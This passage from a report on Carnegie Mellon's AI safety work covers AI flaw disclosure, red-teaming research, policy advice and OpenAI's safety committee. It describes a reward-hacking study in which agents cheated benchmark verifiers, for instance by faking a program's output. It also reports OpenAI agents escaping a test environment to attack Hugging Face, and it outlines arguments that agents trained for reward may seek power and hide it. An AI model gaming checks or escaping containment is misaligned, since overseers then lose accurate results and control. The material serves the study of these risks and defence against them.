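Strom worked on the connection to VINCE. CERT/CC and AISIRT staff will review reports sent there and, where warranted, arrange disclosure with the affected companies, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) acknowledges that FLARE-AI was still a demonstration when it opened to the public on 1 July 2026, and that only a few organisations had agreed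 to receive reports directly. The university's headline was therefore premature if it meant that the whole network was working. Security researchers tried early versions by filing flaws they had already found, but Longpre and colleagues leave it to later work to measure whether the system leads to more reports or faster repairs.

### Whether security disclosure suits AI

The SEI wants the existing security system to handle flaws in AI. Sinha and colleagues argue that most AI products are models wrapped in many layers of ordinary software, and attackers will target the weakest part. A centre that dealt only with flaws in models would miss attacks that combine them with flaws in the surrounding software. It would also have to build relationships and procedures that CERT/CC already has.

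Others think AI needs something new. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, propose a separate process that also covers harms outside security. Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues, in *Mind the Gap*, go further and argue that adapting the existing methods to AI security is "doomed to fail". They give several reasons:

- Security databases record which weaknesses exist. In AI, people already know that nearly every model has them, so it would be more useful to record which ones attackers exploit.
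- A software bug is a single fault, but an attack on a model can take countless forms, and each successful input could count as an incident.
- A waiting period is meant to give the maker time for a repair, and there may be no repair.
- The cause may be bad training data, a reused model or faulty code, and it may be impossible to prove which.
- Outsiders often can't reproduce a flaw without a model or data that the company keeps secret.

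They suggest that companies collect harmful inputs and share them in batches, and that an independent body oversee the reporting. To protect trade secrets, a company could show the cause of a flaw on a public model instead of its own.

The argument about numbers is the hardest for the SEI to answer. Participants in Gray Swan's 2025 contest made 62,000 successful attacks in a month, and no coordinator could spend 45 days negotiating over each. Grouping attacks into classes would help, but someone would still have to decide which attacks belong together. Still, "doomed to fail" is too strong, because CERT/CC got one warning to seven competing companies in 2025, though the results are unclear. The two camps also overlap. Sean McGregor and Kevin Paeth, who co-wrote *Mind the Gap*, later worked on FLARE-AI, which feeds reports into CERT/CC's system.

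Either approach needs companies that are willing to receive reports. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined 264 companies that sell AI products. Of these, 36% had no public channel for reporting flaws, compared with 8% of those that develop the underlying models. Of all the companies, 18% explicitly mentioned AI flaws in their disclosure policies. The table shows how many of those policies accepted or excluded some common types of flaw.

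| Type of flaw | Policies that accept it | Policies that exclude it |
|---|---|---|
| Improper access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Copying a model through its answers (model extraction) | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucinations | 1 | 6 |

The numbers are small, but companies clearly prefer reports about stolen data or stolen models to reports about what a model says. Google says it excludes jailbreaks because they affect only the user's own session and may be infeasible to fix fully. The first reason is weak when a jailbreak helps someone harm other people. The exclusions also strengthen the case for an outside coordinator, since CERT/CC accepted two jailbreaks that most of these policies would have excluded. However, CERT/CC can't make companies act on the warnings it publishes.

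### What red-teaming shows

Companies also look for flaws themselves, often by red-teaming, or testing a system by simulated attack. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI mentioned red-teaming eight times. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) asked in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* whether it deserved so much trust. The team included Anusha Sinha of the SEI and Hoda Heidari and Zachary Lipton of the university.

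They examined six exercises, on Microsoft's Bing Chat, OpenAI's GPT-4, DeepMind's Gopher, two versions of Anthropic's Claude, and several models at a public hacking event. Every exercise uncovered harmful behaviour, including some that more systematic tests seemed to have missed. None led to a decision to withhold the model. The companies proposed or made various changes in response, but they often published too little for outsiders to judge whether the changes worked. The six cases come from public reports, and companies may do more in private.

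A red team's findings depend heavily on who is on the team and how much time they have. Paid members of the public typically spent 30 to 50 minutes on a task, and some kept returning to the easiest kinds of harm to produce. Experts had far longer, and two of the exercises ran for six or seven months before release. A report of few problems in an area may therefore mean only that nobody tried hard to find them. Employees may be reluctant to recommend blocking their own company's product, and outside testers usually lack the power to block it.

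Feffer and colleagues also reviewed 104 research papers. Of these, 69 covered only risks that people disagree about, such as offensive language, and 19 covered only risks that nobody would accept, such as leaks of private information. The team thinks the first kind gets too much attention. But they also put some serious risks in that category, such as requests for bomb-making instructions, reasoning that some people would find an answer acceptable in context.

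Flaws usually persisted even after researchers reported them to companies. In one exception, researchers found a way to make ChatGPT reveal its training data, told OpenAI, and waited 90 days before publishing. OpenAI then made the attack less likely to succeed.

Feffer and colleagues conclude that red-teaming is useful but "not a panacea", and that treating it as an answer to every risk comes close to "security theater". They propose questions for testers to answer at each stage. Before starting, for example, a team should state which version of the model it will attack, what kind of attacker it has in mind and how much risk is acceptable. Afterwards, it should report what the work cost, who can see the findings and who is responsible for fixing the flaws.

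A year later Sinha and colleagues, again including Feffer and Heidari, looked to conventional security testing for some of the missing structure. They drew on a review of 99 papers on AI red-teaming and 69 on conventional red-teaming. None of the conventional teams had attacked an AI component, and no AI team had reported scanning or breaking into the surrounding software. Sinha and colleagues want mixed teams that imitate realistic attackers and agree on written rules before they start. They also advise engineers to design systems that do not depend on a perfectly secure model, because some flaws will remain whatever the testers find.

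## Advising governments and overseeing OpenAI

Governments and company boards can order changes that CERT/CC can only request. People from Carnegie Mellon advise federal and state officials, and Zico Kolter chairs the committee that oversees safety at OpenAI.

### Policy advice

The Block Center for Technology and Society's *The United States Government's Role in Harnessing Technology for Future Prosperity* is a memo to the administration and Congress that took office in January 2025. Its main proposals on safety were to:

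- fund research on how to evaluate AI systems, through NIST and other federal agencies
- make evaluation mandatory for high-risk uses such as healthcare and law enforcement, with regulators rating systems for fairness, robustness and security
- divide liability for harm among developers, deployers and users according to how much control each had
- keep logs of what AI systems do, so that auditors can check them

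The memo also called for an "AI GI Bill" to retrain workers and for more money for the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which gives researchers computing power and data.

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 supported NAIRR, research on evaluation and closer tracking of AI's effect on jobs, but did not make evaluation mandatory. The Block Center had asked for all three kinds of support, but so had many other organisations, so the overlap doesn't show that the memo had any effect. The White House mostly accepted the proposals for research and spending, some of which would benefit universities like Carnegie Mellon, and left out those that would have put duties on companies.

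Part of the memo's optimism about AI and productivity was based on a 2024 paper by Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then a doctoral student at MIT. MIT disowned the paper in May 2025 because it had no confidence in the data. The memo's safety proposals don't depend on the paper.

Ramayya Krishnan, then dean of the university's Heinz College, presented similar ideas to the Senate in September 2023. He wanted developers to document their training data in a standard form, like a nutrition label, and a response network for AI failures modelled on CERT/CC. The SEI's AI incident response team, which began work the month before he testified, does some of what such a network would do.

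Krishnan also sat on the National AI Advisory Committee, which advises the president. Its first-year report supported NAIRR, which a task force set up by Congress had already designed. The government launched a pilot version in January 2024.

The university had a more direct role in Pennsylvania. Governor Josh Shapiro came to Carnegie Mellon in September 2023 to sign an order creating a board to govern the state's use of generative AI, and the Block Center agreed to advise it. The state then gave ChatGPT to 175 employees in 14 agencies. They estimated that it saved them an average of 95 minutes on each day they used it, but people tend to be poor judges of how long a task would otherwise have taken. The state's Office of Administration ran the pilot, so its results provide little evidence about the value of the university's advice.

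### Measuring AI for the government

In February 2024 Carnegie Mellon joined the AI Safety Institute Consortium, a group of more than 200 companies, universities and other organisations that NIST assembled to help its new AI Safety Institute develop ways of testing AI. In March 2025 NIST sent members a revised agreement that dropped AI safety, responsible AI and fairness from the skills it wanted from them, and added a reference to reducing "ideological bias". In June the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

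The university has its own role through AIMSEC, a centre for which NIST announced $6 million in September 2024. Krishnan co-wrote eight of the 20 papers AIMSEC lists, and the subjects range from organ-transplant guidance to cultural details in AI-written stories.

*Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026), one of the papers most relevant to safety, is about reward hacking, the cheating that Gray Swan also tests for. A benchmark for AI agents usually relies on a verifier, a program that checks the result of a task. Zhong, Segal and colleagues measured how many verifiers agents can fool and tried to automate fixing them.

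They first told three leading models to find shortcuts in 1,968 tasks from five benchmarks, without showing them the verifiers. The models managed to cheat on 323 tasks, or 16%. One task was to set up a virtual display with three screen resolutions, but some agents instead replaced the program that reports the resolutions with one that printed the expected answer. An AI judge separated cheating from honest solutions, and the researchers found no mistakes when they checked the first 49 tasks it had flagged. The 16% is the share of tasks on which a model can cheat when told to, not how often models cheat unprompted.

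The repair method uses three agents in a loop:

1. A hacker tries to pass without doing the task, with up to three attempts per round.
2. If it succeeds, a fixer changes the verifier to block the trick.
3. A solver attempts the task honestly. If the new verifier rejects its solution, the change is undone.

The loop stops when the hacker fails all three attempts or after about ten rounds. The hacker may read the verifier's code, which helps it find tricks that a stronger model might discover later. Fixers working on different tasks share their repairs.

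All the agents in the loop ran on Gemini 3 Flash, a fairly weak model. Zhong and colleagues then attacked the repaired verifiers with stronger models. KernelBench tests whether an agent can write fast code for graphics chips, and Terminal Bench covers a wide range of computer tasks.

| Attempts that passed the verifier | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| KernelBench, publicly known tricks (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 62% | 0% |
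| KernelBench, the model's own tricks (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 76% | 0% |
| KernelBench, the model's own tricks (Claude Opus 4.7) | 61% | 0% |
| Terminal Bench, publicly known tricks (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 50% | 39% |
| Terminal Bench, the model's own tricks (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 39% | 17% |
| Terminal Bench, honest attempts (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 76% | 65% |

The zeros for KernelBench arose because the final verifier rejected every honest attempt. To save computing power, the team had replaced the solver for this benchmark with a single reference solution. That solution never used the standard method of submitting code, so nothing stopped the fixer from blocking that method. After the team had the fixer relax two of its defences, the verifier accepted 98% of Gemini's honest attempts and 92% of Claude's, and still blocked all the attacks. The final test used only one KernelBench task, although the 100 tasks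 in the set share the same verifier.

Terminal Bench has more varied tasks, and its results are probably more typical of other benchmarks. The loop more than halved the success of the model's own tricks but did much less against tricks devised by people. It also made the verifiers reject honest work more often. Some tasks may be impossible to fix. In one, the agent must overwrite a file several times before deleting it, which looks the same as ordinary deletion inside the test environment.

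The team published its repaired verifiers, but scores will become more reliable only if the people who run the benchmarks adopt them. AIMSEC shares credit for the paper, as three of the six authors work outside the university. Zhong and colleagues also thank UK AISI, the trading firm Jane Street, Schmidt Sciences and Coefficient Giving for support.

### The powers of OpenAI's safety committee

Kolter joined OpenAI's board and its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) in August 2024. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was also on the committee but left it later that year, and Kolter became chair.

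The post became more important in October 2025, when OpenAI restructured. Its original nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of a new for-profit company that could raise money more easily. The attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to object, on conditions. OpenAI's agreement with the California Attorney General (2025) names Kolter as chair and sets out the committee's position:

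- The SSC belongs to the foundation, not the company.
- A contract between the two gives the SSC "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security.
- The SSC can require safeguards, and can halt a release even if the model meets OpenAI's own risk thresholds.
- The chair may not be a director of the company but can attend all its board and committee meetings, and receives the same regular information as its directors.
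- On safety and security, the company's board must consider only OpenAI's mission, not the financial interests of shareholders.

The conditions in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) are much the same. In O'Brien's *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (2025), Kolter said the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had. But OpenAI now has to notify California before materially changing those powers, and disputes over the agreement go to a court in San Francisco.

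Opinions differed on how much this would matter. Robert Bartlett, a Stanford law professor, told KPBS (2025) that the committee was meant to have a "pretty active role" under the deal. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), because he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group that has often criticised OpenAI, thought Kolter was a good choice and was "cautiously optimistic", particularly if the committee could hire staff.

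Staffing is still in dispute. *OpenAI Report Card*, which critics of the restructuring published about a year later, claims that the California agreement requires the foundation to staff the SSC properly. The agreement contains no such clause, but it does require the company to give the foundation, free of charge, the staff and other resources it reasonably needs. If the two disagree, the foundation's board decides, so the board could get the committee more help if it wanted to.

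The committee's power to halt a release also can't prevent harm from unreleased models. In July 2026, news broke that OpenAI agents running on unreleased models had escaped a closed test environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The committee's general authority covers model development, but the agreement doesn't explicitly give it the power to stop a training run.

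### What Kolter and Christiano think of the risks

Kolter takes a broad view of the committee's job. "Very much we're not just talking about existential concerns here," he told O'Brien. He mentioned agents that leak data after reading malicious text, theft of a model's weights, help with biological weapons and cyberattacks, and the effects of chatbots on mental health. He also said that very few people, even in machine learning, had anticipated how fast capabilities and risks would grow.

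In 2026 he testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, where he described how the company's roughly 200 safety staff were divided into teams, according to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*. He said that other teams had taken over some of the research of two disbanded safety groups. One team he described worked on preparedness for severe risks. OpenAI later dissolved it, shortly before the Hugging Face attack, according to *OpenAI Report Card*.

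Paul Christiano, who joined the foundation's board and the SSC on 9 September 2026, is more worried about losing control of AI altogether. He led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method of training chatbots. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% within a year and 15% within three years, but stressed that these were rough personal estimates.

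He argues that once AI can do AI research by itself, each improvement makes it a better researcher, which could lead to superintelligence within months. He also argues that companies train agents to get as much reward as possible, which could teach the agents to seek power and hide what they are doing. He thinks neither OpenAI nor the industry is on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, and wants outsiders to judge companies by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

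Christiano's appointment also met a condition of the California agreement, about seven weeks before the deadline. He and Kolter are the only ones of the foundation's 11 directors who are not on the company's board, and he attends its meetings as a non-voting observer.

### The committee's record in 2026

The committee is hard to assess by Christiano's standard. Kolter told O'Brien that it could ask OpenAI to delay a release until certain safeguards were in place. He would not say whether it had ever delayed or changed one, because its proceedings are confidential. OpenAI held back several models and training runs in 2026, but the public explanations came from the company and its executives.

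| Date in 2026 | Event | What is public about who decided |
|---|---|---|
| 18 August | OpenAI announces a pause in some frontier training | The company and Altman explained it |
| 28 August | OpenAI restarts a large training run | The company said it had met new safety requirements |
| Early September | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra | The SSC has the final say on releases |
| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI pauses training and evaluation of its most capable models | The company explained it |
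| 28 September | News breaks that OpenAI has shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI's safety chief explained it |

The August pause followed the Hugging Face attack and early evidence that Astra might be dangerously good at hacking, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) quoted Altman as writing that OpenAI had always said it would act if capabilities were "outstripping the pace of safety and alignment". OpenAI later wrote that it used the time to isolate its training systems better and expand monitoring. The committee may still have ordered the pause, approved it or simply heard about it.

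The release of Astra is the decision most likely to have been made by the committee itself. 凤凰网's *OpenAI宣布知名AI末日论者加入董事会 安全审查持续收紧* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the SSC as having the final say on new models, including Astra, so the committee presumably approved the release. As of 10 September Kolter had not commented publicly on the summer's security incidents, and OpenAI had not answered reporters' questions about his position.

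The second pause came after a research model gained limited internet access, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. During the pause, Reuters reported that the company had dropped plans to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had not met the company's standards in alignment tests. This shows that OpenAI's staff can stop a release. It would be stronger evidence of the committee's independence if it blocked a model that executives wanted to release, but the public might never learn of this because the committee's proceedings are confidential.

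OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company's long-term aim is a full safety case, the kind of argument that UL 4600 requires for driverless vehicles. Such documents would give the committee something to check before training goes further, when its power to halt a release is weakest.

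In October, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed the week before, appealed to the committee and two other oversight groups in a letter titled *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They denied leaking a story to the press and said their contacts with outside safety organisations had been part of their jobs. Wang had also opened a sensitive email meant for an executive, but she said she did so by accident and reported it within minutes. The letter gives only the researchers' side, and it does not accuse the committee of ordering the dismissals.

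They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to bring in outside auditors, to preserve the ability to monitor models' reasoning, and to let staff raise concerns and work with outside experts without fear. The last request matters especially to the SSC because its part-time directors depend on what employees tell them. Attending every board meeting won't give them that information if safety researchers become afraid to speak.

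OpenAI went ahead with outside auditors on 16 November, naming Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its first "embedded assessors". They received narrower access than the "employee-like access" Altman had promised in September, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that none could read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two seemed free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that assessors could ask to speak to more people and that it expected to deepen the arrangement over time.

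### Kolter's conflicting roles

Kolter leads a university department, oversees safety at OpenAI and advises Gray Swan, the company he co-founded, which sells safety tests to AI developers. These jobs call for the same expertise, so his interests can conflict. If the SSC required more outside testing, Gray Swan could gain business. As chair, he also sees confidential information about OpenAI's models that would be valuable to Gray Swan, whose business is attacking models to test them. Gray Swan also publishes rankings of OpenAI's models, which raises the same conflict. At the university, some of his work is funded by a research programme to which OpenAI offers access to its models.

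None of this is evidence that Kolter has acted improperly. When OpenAI (2024) announced his appointment, it disclosed his positions at Gray Swan and the engineering company Bosch, but not when he would have to recuse himself from a decision. The California agreement requires OpenAI to have "robust" conflict-of-interest policies without specifying what they must contain.

Other directors have conflicts involving far more money. *OpenAI Report Card* describes a $20 billion contract between OpenAI and Cerebras, a chip company in which Altman and another director, Adam D'Angelo, held personal stakes. D'Angelo was on the SSC when Kolter joined it.

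OpenAI has been more explicit about outside assessors. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on disclosing their conflicts and on cooling-off periods. Christiano's position is also clearer than Kolter's, at least on the government side. He remains a senior technical adviser at CAISI, which evaluates AI models, and the OpenAI Foundation says he will recuse himself at CAISI from everything concerning OpenAI and from all model evaluations. Kolter could publish a similar statement on whether he takes part when the SSC discusses Gray Swan's tests or considers hiring the company.
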